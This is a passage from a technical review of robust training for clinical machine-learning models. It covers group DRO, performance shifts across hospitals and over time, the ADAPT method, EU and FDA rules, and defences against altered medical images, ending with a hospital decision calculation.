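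Balanced sampling, which draws equally often from every group, can achieve much of this gain without a worst-case objective. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, ordinary training scored 47.8% on the worst group, balanced sampling 83.3%, and group DRO 88.9%. Balanced sampling was also close to group DRO on bird photographs (88.0% against 91.4%), but fell further behind on a language task (64.8% against 77.7%). A clinical test of group DRO should therefore compare it with both balanced sampling and ordinary training.

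### Why a broad set makes a model too cautious

A developer who does not know which groups matter might try to guard against every possible reweighting of the training patients, including one that puts all the weight on a single patient. Suppose two patients have identical records and only one of them died. Any model will have a loss of at least 0.69, the loss at a predicted probability of 50%, on at least one of them. A model that predicts a 50% risk of death for everyone is clinically useless, but no other model can beat it under this objective because its loss is 0.69 for every patient.

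In group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues use groups to avoid such implausible worst cases. They allow the mixture of groups to change completely but assume that the mix of patients within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that group DRO did worse on bird photographs when the mix of species within the smallest group changed. A hospital's patients over 75 could change in the same way if a new nursing home opened nearby.

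### Tests across patient groups

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested these methods on five tasks. They grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity. Three tasks used the records of 212,140 Stanford patients to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, or readmission within 30 days. The other two predicted death in intensive care, one with the 21,139 stays that Harutyunyan and colleagues used and the other with 30,680 patients from hospitals across the United States.

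They compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, and choosing the model's settings by its performance on the worst-performing group. They also tried five forms of distributionally robust training. These measured a group's performance by its raw loss, its loss adjusted for how common the outcome is, its AUC, or its loss with one of two adjustments for group size.

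Few of the alternatives improved on ordinary training. In predicting deaths at Stanford, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.827 overall but only 0.73 for patients aged 75 and over. The robust methods' only gain on this task was slightly better calibration for that group. When Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients by age, robust training also made predictions worse for younger patients. For both intensive care tasks, ordinary training was best overall and for every group, including the worst-performing one.

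Group DRO's use of raw loss may explain some of this. About 0.6% of the Stanford patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 and over. A model that predicted only the average death rate for each group would have an average loss of 0.037 in the younger group and 0.171 in the older one. Group DRO would therefore shift weight to the older patients even if the model's predictions for them could not be improved. In Pfohl and colleagues' tests, the version that adjusts for how common the outcome is did the least harm to younger patients.

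The study used large datasets and flexible networks, so it does not show whether robust training helps with small cohorts or simpler models. Some groups were too small for precise estimates. If a hospital wants better predictions for a particular group, Pfohl and colleagues advise collecting data on more of its patients or recording measurements that predict the outcome better.

In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) address the problem with raw loss more generally by minimising the largest excess loss, which is a group's loss minus an estimate of the lowest loss achievable for that group. Suppose patients who only filled in a questionnaire have a loss of 0.60 and could reach 0.58, while patients who also had blood tests have a loss of 0.40 and could reach 0.25. Group DRO would concentrate on the questionnaire-only group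 because its loss is higher, even though that loss can fall by only 0.02. The excess-loss method would concentrate on the group with blood tests, whose loss can fall by 0.15.

The results are mixed. In predicting cardiovascular disease among 17,005 adults in a US health survey, group DRO, using only the information available for everyone, had a worst-group loss of 0.523, lower than both ordinary training on the same information (0.551) and the new method (0.548). Among 920 patients at four cardiology hospitals, group DRO again did slightly better than ordinary training (0.619 against 0.628). But a separate ordinary model for each hospital, using everything that hospital had recorded, reached 0.572, and the new method reached 0.561, so using more of the hospitals' data helped far more than changing the objective.

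The achievable loss is also hard to estimate for a small group. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, Konti and colleagues lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027 to allow for uncertainty. That would make the hospital seem to have much more room for improvement than it probably does.

Results on chest X-rays are similar. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained networks on two large US collections and grouped patients by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. No method, including group DRO, significantly outperformed balanced sampling for the worst-performing group. Methods designed to equalise error rates between groups did so by making predictions worse for everyone.

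Wrong labels complicate such tests. The software that labelled the X-rays had an F1 score of only 54.3% for "no finding" against radiologists' labels on one of the collections. A group with many wrong labels will have a high loss, so group DRO will put more weight on those wrong labels.

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for rare X-ray findings. With group DRO, the network missed 54.0% of rare findings, down from 66.5%. However, the test set had only 1,500 images, and the 95% intervals overlap widely (37% to 71% with group DRO and 51% to 82% without it). Calibration error also rose from 0.012 to 0.044. For another network in the same study, changing the decision thresholds for rare findings reduced the share missed from 47.1% to 26.9% without retraining. A hospital should try this first and count the extra false alarms that lower thresholds cause.

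### Tests at hospitals outside the training data

When the groups are hospitals, a developer may hope that good performance at the worst training hospital will carry over to a new one. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary training with group DRO and six other methods designed to generalise to new sites. To predict deaths in intensive care, they trained models on three US regions and tested them on the South. For chest X-rays, they trained on two US collections and tested on PadChest, the only one of their four collections from outside the United States.

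They also created an artificial shift by adding a copy of the outcome to the intensive care records. The copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the South. The table gives the AUC at the test site. The last column is for an ordinary model trained on data from that site.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Trained at the test site |
|---|---|---|---|
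| Death in intensive care | 0.879 | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| Eight X-ray labels | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.894 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.841 |
| Death, with the misleading copy | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.963 |

The first row provides little evidence about robustness, because the model trained elsewhere did at least as well in the South as the local model. The X-ray networks did lose accuracy at the new site, and group DRO did not restore it. Its advantage of 0.007 for pneumonia is far smaller than the variation of about 0.05 between repeated runs.

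Group DRO failed in the last row because the copy was a good predictor in all three training regions. No mixture of those regions contains a population where it is misleading. In the linear example, group DRO could discard the machine label only because the training data included hospital B, where the label's meaning was reversed.

Choosing the settings on different data helped much more. When Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues chose them on a fourth set of patients, for whom the copy was right only half the time, the AUC rose to 0.678 for ordinary training and 0.677 for group DRO. A developer with data from one unusual hospital may therefore gain more by using it to choose between models than by changing the training objective.

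*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a later study of intensive care, also found that models lost real performance at new hospitals, but that no specialised algorithm consistently beat ordinary training on pooled data. Models trained on as few as three pooled datasets matched the best model trained on a single one. Even models that still ranked patients well often needed recalibration. *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* reports that training on several cohorts can beat training on a single cohort of the same total size, so the benefit of pooling does not come only from having more patients.

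Training on local data helps if there is enough of it. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, a convolutional network trained on US patients had an AUC of 0.689 on a Swiss dataset. A network trained on all the Swiss training data reached 0.748, but one trained on 5% of that data reached only 0.567. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found that simple models such as logistic regression transferred between hospitals more reliably than complex ones, which often overfitted to local patterns.

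### Changes over time

Patient records also change over time within a hospital. Treatments change, US hospitals switched to a new diagnosis coding system in 2015, and the COVID-19 pandemic altered who came to hospital and why. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* gives the example of a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic. The model, developed with data from 2013 to 2015, performed worse than expected and raised many false alarms on Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019.

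Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, treated three-year periods as the groups. They predicted death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator among patients at a Boston hospital. Performance declined most for sepsis, where a model trained on data from 2008–2010 had an AUC 0.090 lower on patients from 2017–2019 than one trained on that later period.

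Among 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the old model would miss 4 of the 11 and raise 25 false alarms in its own period. In 2017–2019, it would miss 5 and raise 32 false alarms. Ordinary training on all data from 2008 to 2016 would reduce these to 3 missed cases and 29 false alarms. Group DRO and the other specialised methods performed slightly better or slightly worse than that ordinary model. Training on more recent data therefore improved results more than changing the training objective.

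### ADAPT

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, propose a narrower worst case for changes over time. Their method, ADAPT, builds a set of possible future models from past and present ones:

1. It fits a separate model to each past year and another to half of the current year's patients. Each is a generalised linear model, in this case a form of logistic regression, so a list of coefficients describes it completely.
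2. It forms weighted averages of these coefficient lists, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. It keeps only the mixtures that still predict well for the other half of the current patients.
3. It treats every remaining mixture as a possible future and chooses the model with the best worst-case result, measured relative to the current-year model.

A short calculation can approximate the third step. It finds the mixture in the set whose predictions differ least from those of the current-year model. The hospital needs only the coefficients from past years, not the old patient records.

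The limit in the second step is halfway between the loss of the current-year model and the loss of the best mixture of past models, both measured on the held-out patients. If these losses are 0.20 and 0.16, the limit is 0.18. The current-year model's loss is above the limit, so ADAPT moves from that model towards the past models until the loss falls to 0.18. If the two losses are reversed, the current-year model is within the limit, and ADAPT returns it unchanged because no mixture is closer to it than itself. ADAPT therefore uses past models only when they predict current patients better than the current-year model does. Much of its benefit may come from stabilising a model fitted to a single year's data.

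The older maximin method lacks the second step. It allows every mixture and measures improvement against a model that gives everyone the same risk, so it selects the mixture closest to that model. If a diagnosis raised the log-odds of suicide by 1.0 in one year and 0.2 in another, maximin would use 0.2. If the effect was slightly negative in a third year, maximin would use 0, and the diagnosis would not affect the predicted risk.

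### Suicide risk at two health systems

Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on patients with a mental health diagnosis, 412,943 at Mass General Brigham in Boston and 235,097 at Duke University's health system. The models predicted whether a patient would attempt suicide in the year after a randomly chosen visit. They used 103 features from diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests, plus age, gender and race. The team trained the models only on the Boston data and used the Duke data as an external test set.

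The comparison included TransGLM, which also adapts past models to current data but does not account for a worst case. The table gives the mean AUC. In the "same year" columns, the test patients came from the final training year. In the "2020" columns, the test patients were seen in 2020, and the models were trained on data up to various earlier years.

| Method | Boston, same year | Duke, same year | Boston, 2020 | Duke, 2020 |
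|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.881 | 0.800 |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.758 |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.749 | 0.808 | 0.730 |

ADAPT had the highest average in every column. Its advantage over pooling was 0.015 in Boston when the data were current and 0.035 when the models were older. AUCs in Boston were higher for 2020, but attempts that year may have been easier to predict, and the "same year" figures average over many test years. The higher AUCs are therefore not evidence that models improve with age.

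To measure ageing, Xiong and colleagues compared an old model with a new one on the same test year:

ageing loss = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

Loss is expressed as a percentage of the new model's advantage over chance. After eight years, the average loss in Boston was 7.65% for ADAPT, 12.1% for pooling and more than 17% for training on a single year. Maximin had the smallest loss, at 5.16%.

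Maximin's figure is misleading because the method starts from a much lower AUC. For the test years in the eight-year comparison, the lowest AUC of a new model was 0.721 for maximin and 0.833 for ADAPT. Applying the average losses to these values gives

0.721 − 0.0516 × 0.221 ≈ 0.710 for maximin

0.833 − 0.0765 × 0.333 ≈ 0.808 for ADAPT

An eight-year-old ADAPT model would still perform far better than a new maximin model. A method that hardly distinguishes between patients has little accuracy to lose, so any report of how much a model's performance declines over time should also give the AUC itself.

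The evidence for ADAPT is narrower than the evidence against group DRO. Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT only with generalised linear models. They suggest applying it to the last layers of a pre-trained neural network but did not try this. They also did not compare it with ordinary training that gives recent years more weight, which is simpler and might achieve much of the same gain.

The evaluation was retrospective, so it does not show whether clinicians using the predictions would prevent any suicide attempts. It included 20 patients without an attempt for each patient with one, which makes attempts more common in the data than in practice. This hardly affects the AUC, but a clinic would have to recalibrate the predicted risks before using them and check them again as the data change.

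ADAPT also protects only against futures that resemble the past. If a diagnosis raised the log-odds by between 0.2 and 0.8 in every year on record, no mixture of those years can represent a future in which it raises them by 1.2 or lowers them. The mathematics assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that only the relation between their records and the outcome changes. In simulations with a sudden change, ADAPT's accuracy fell as the change grew, though more slowly than that of the other methods. Xiong and colleagues accept that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures.

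## Deciding whether robust training is enough for clinical use

No training method protects against every change in a clinical model's input data, and robust training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered data. A hospital or manufacturer has to decide whether robust training is worth that loss and which other safeguards to use, and the law leaves most of this decision to them.

### What regulators ask for

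*Article 15* of the EU AI Act sets separate requirements for accidents and attacks. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. They must also resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their outputs, which includes having measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control adversarial examples. Because these measures include detection as well as prevention, a manufacturer could argue that checking for altered inputs suits its product better than robust training. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the measure used, but the article doesn't mention robust accuracy and sets no minimum for either.

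These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their start date to 2 August 2028 for devices that are high-risk because they need an outside assessment before sale. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A model already on the market by the 2028 date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission may also limit duties that overlap with equally protective device law.

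The 2028 date could still become irrelevant for medical devices. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate revision of device law that, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, would exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements, though the Commission could impose some of them later. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, notes that Parliament and Council rejected this exemption in the Omnibus. It was still under discussion in the device revision in September 2026, when the German association of TÜV testing companies warned against it in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

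The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), in February. It covers secure design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers should submit before sale. Its recommendations are non-binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes. Section 524B of the federal device law is binding and requires makers of internet-connected devices, for example, to have a plan for security flaws that emerge after sale, but it does not prescribe how to train a model.

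The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists seven AI risks that manufacturers should address, including model evasion (the use of adversarial examples) and performance drift, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*. A final version is on the FDA's list of planned guidance. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports that the FDA recommends adversarial training, input verification, integrity checks, watermarking, anomaly detection and continuous monitoring.

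None of these texts requires robust training or a minimum robust accuracy. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, finds that regulators rarely require any adversarial testing. The EU's technical standards may set more specific tests, but they are late, which was one reason for the delay to 2028.

### Other safeguards

Each safeguard protects against different failures, and several of them work only if a person is available to deal with the cases they flag.

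| Safeguard | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Small alterations of the kind used in training | Larger changes, forged findings, poisoned training data |
| Detector of altered inputs | Alterations like those it has seen | Fainter ones, and those designed to fool the detector |
| Ensemble built to disagree | Alterations that fool some of its networks | Alterations that fool all of them in the same way |
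| Hashes and access control | Changes to a file after capture | Changes before capture, poor image quality |
| Monitoring after release | Lasting falls in performance | Rare or targeted tampering |
| Retraining | Gradual changes in patients or equipment | Tampering with single inputs |
| Independent reading by a clinician | Model errors on inputs that still look the same to a person | Forged findings |

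**Detection.** Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained five detectors to recognise altered CT, mammogram and MRI images. At ε = 0.004, about one grey level, the best detector distinguished clean images from PGD-altered ones with 100% accuracy on CT and mammograms and 90.0% on MRI. Fainter alterations were harder to detect but less likely to change the diagnosis. They then used test sets in which half the images were altered to compare detection with adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy of the diagnosis.

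| Defence | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detection | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

The percentages for the two defences measure different things, although Joel and colleagues call the defences comparable. Detection removes the images it flags as altered, so the 76.4% for mammograms is the network's accuracy on the unaltered half, and someone still has to read the other half. The 66.6% for adversarial training covers every image, but it may be too high. The results of almost exactly 50% without a defence suggest that the attack reversed the network's wrong answers as well as its right ones, as it apparently did in the group's 2021 study.

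False alarms are a bigger problem in daily use, when nearly every image is unaltered. Judging from the published MRI figures, the detector wrongly flagged about a fifth of the unaltered images. A department with 1,000 such scans a day, one of them altered, would have to investigate about 200 to find it. As in Ma and colleagues' detection test, the attacks also targeted the diagnostic network but not the detector.

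**Ensembles.** Several networks trained on the same task often fail on the same altered input because they have learned the same features. Wiedeman and Wang (2024) tried to prevent this in two ways in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*. Decorrelation adds a penalty during training when the networks' internal features are linearly related. Fourier partitioning gives each network a different band of frequencies, so one might receive the slow waves of an ECG and another the fast detail. If the networks then give different results for a recording, the system flags it as uncertain and a clinician can read the trace.

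They tested the ensembles on single-lead and 12-lead ECGs, using both PGD and the smoothed attack of Han, Hu and colleagues, and adapted the attacks to target all the networks at once. They scored an ensemble by how often it was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. On single-lead recordings, combining both methods gave the best score under stronger attacks. Adversarial training made the ensemble more accurate under attack but less accurate on unaltered recordings, slightly for single-lead ECGs and considerably for 12-lead ones. Decorrelation added about 10 minutes to a training time of nearly six hours per network.

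A disagreeing ensemble therefore suits a service where clinicians can promptly read uncertain recordings. It is less suitable for an unattended monitor, which must give an answer. An attacker who wants only to cause delay could also alter many recordings slightly and overwhelm the clinicians with uncertain cases.

A hospital that uses hashes computed at capture to detect altered scans has to store the hashes separately or sign them with a secret key. Otherwise, if an intruder replaces both a scan and its hash, the two will still match. The hospital also has to record legitimate processing, such as compression, because it changes the hash too.

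The main guidance for hospital practice is *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* by Chen, Desjardins and colleagues (2025), a white paper from two US radiology bodies. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, it covers access control, device security and recovery after an attack, and should replace guidance from 2019. Four of its authors presented the advice at a 2026 meeting. Keen reports that they called for regular staff training and several layers of physical, technical and administrative protection at both vendors and hospitals. They also warned against loading discs or USB drives into hospital systems without checking them carefully. A patient's disc can carry an altered scan past every control on the internal network. There appear to be no published measurements of how much tampering these controls prevent.

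A hospital can monitor a model by comparing its answers with later confirmed diagnoses. Suppose a model normally finds 90% of 1,000 true cases a year, and an attacker causes it to miss nearly all of a chosen 1% of those cases. The expected number found falls from 900 to about 892, but the yearly total already varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 9. The attack would therefore go unnoticed in the totals, whereas a drop in sensitivity to 80% caused by a new scanner would soon be noticed.

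Retraining can partly correct a lasting fall in performance, as retraining on more recent data did for Guo and colleagues' sepsis predictions. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a US manufacturer can have a plan for such updates authorised in advance. Changes that follow the plan then need no supplementary application, provided that the device remains safe and effective. The manufacturer must make the changes exactly as planned, according to Ballard Spahr (2025), so a plan for a robust model should include repeating the attack tests after each update.

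Attackers can also poison new training data. Abtahi reports that 100 to 500 poisoned samples have been enough to compromise healthcare models, regardless of dataset size. In a dataset of a million images, 250 poisoned images would be 0.025%. Abtahi proposes running the new version of a model alongside earlier ones and having radiologists review the cases on which the versions disagree, but nobody has yet validated this on real patients.

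**Clinician review.** Clinicians rarely notice small alterations but usually still reach the right diagnosis, as the cardiologists in the *ECGadv* test did. A clinician who reads the trace before seeing the model's answer could therefore correct the model's resulting error, but would probably not catch a forged finding. This protection also disappears if the model decides which scans a clinician reads. The *ECGadv* test measured how well cardiologists read altered recordings, not how often clinicians overrule a wrong model in routine practice.

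### A worked decision

Suppose a hospital can choose between a standard model and a robust one. Among 1,000 patients who have the disease, the standard model finds 90% on unaltered scans and the robust one 87%, so robust training misses 30 more. When an attacker applies a harmful alteration, they find 5% and 65%. If p is the share of true cases with altered scans, the expected numbers found are

standard: 900 × (1 − p) + 50 × p = 900 − 850p

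robust: 870 × (1 − p) + 650 × p = 870 − 220p

The two models find the same number of cases when 30 = 630p, or p ≈ 0.048, so the robust model finds more cases overall only if attackers alter more than about 4.8% of true cases. At 1%, the standard model would find about 892 cases and the robust model 868. At 10%, the standard model would find about 815 and the robust model 848.

More generally, if robust training lowers sensitivity by c percentage points on unaltered scans and raises it by g percentage points on altered ones, the break-even share of altered scans is c/(c + g).

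| Situation | Loss, c | Gain, g | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 3 | 60 | 4.8% |
| Robust training costs less | 1 | 60 | 1.6% |
| Robust training costs more | 10 | 60 | 14.3% |
| Weaker attack: the models find 50% and 70% | 3 | 20 | 13.0% |
| Blur, not an attack: the models find 70% and 78% | 3 | 8 | 27.3% |

A low break-even share is not enough to justify using the robust model, because false alarms matter as well as misses. If the 1,000 true cases are among 20,000 patients and the robust model's specificity is one percentage point lower, it raises 190 more false alarms among the 19,000 patients without the disease. On the other hand, a hospital might consider a deliberately caused miss worse than an ordinary one. If it counts each deliberately caused miss as five ordinary misses, the break-even share in the first row falls to about 1%.

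### Which figures a hospital can estimate

If the manufacturer supplies a standard version of the model, the hospital can measure c by running both versions on its own past patients with confirmed diagnoses. Suppose that among 1,000 true cases the standard model alone finds 60 and the robust model alone finds 30. The difference of 30 has a standard error of about 9, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 12 to 48 extra missed cases, and the break-even share could be anywhere from 1.9% to 7.5%. With only 100 true cases, the expected difference and its standard error would both be about 3, so the hospital could not tell which model is better.

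The manufacturer or an outside group has to measure the gain g through security testing. If a better attack later reduced the robust model's sensitivity from 65% to 45%, the break-even share would rise from 4.8% to 7.0%.

The share p is the hardest value to know, because hospitals have almost no records of tampering. Hashes can help to set an upper limit on it. If a hospital picks 62 true cases at random and every file that reached the model matches its hash from capture, the altered share is below 4.8% with 95% confidence. That would be enough to favour the standard model on total cases found. The check detects only past tampering that occurred after capture, so it cannot rule out future attacks. For ordinary degradation, the hospital can estimate p directly by grading a sample of its scans for blur, noise and exposure, then measure both models' sensitivity on the poor ones.

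If hashes and access controls stopped 90% of attempted alterations and restored the original scans, attackers would have to target about 48% of true cases before the robust model missed fewer patients than the standard model. If clinicians found 80% of the cases that either model missed, robust training would lead to 6 additional missed patients instead of 30, but its benefit would shrink in the same proportion, so the break-even share would stay at 4.8%.

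### Questions for a buyer or reviewer

The order matters, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What decision depends on the model's output, and who would gain from a wrong one? A model that helps a radiologist prioritise scans faces different threats from one that approves insurance payments.
2. Which changes should the model withstand, and do they leave the correct diagnosis the same?
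3. Do those changes occur in this hospital?
4. Do the clean and robust results come from the same model with the same settings? Networks with separate normalisation layers may fail this test.
5. Who attacked the model, with what settings, and did they design the attack for this defence?
6. How many more true cases does it miss on unaltered data than a standard model trained on the same patients? The answer needs a margin of error, as well as separate figures for rare diseases and important patient groups.
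7. Did the manufacturer compare robust training with simpler methods, such as augmentation or balanced sampling?
8. How do the standard and robust models perform on the hospital's own recent patients, including its poor-quality scans?
9. What share of cases would someone have to alter before the robust model found more of them overall, and is there any evidence that the real share is that high?
10. Which safeguards cover the changes that training does not? The hospital should know who checks the hashes, who reads flagged cases, and whether clinicians see the scan before the model's answer.
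11. Which results would lead the manufacturer to retrain or withdraw the model, and will it repeat the attack tests and the comparison on unaltered patients after every update?
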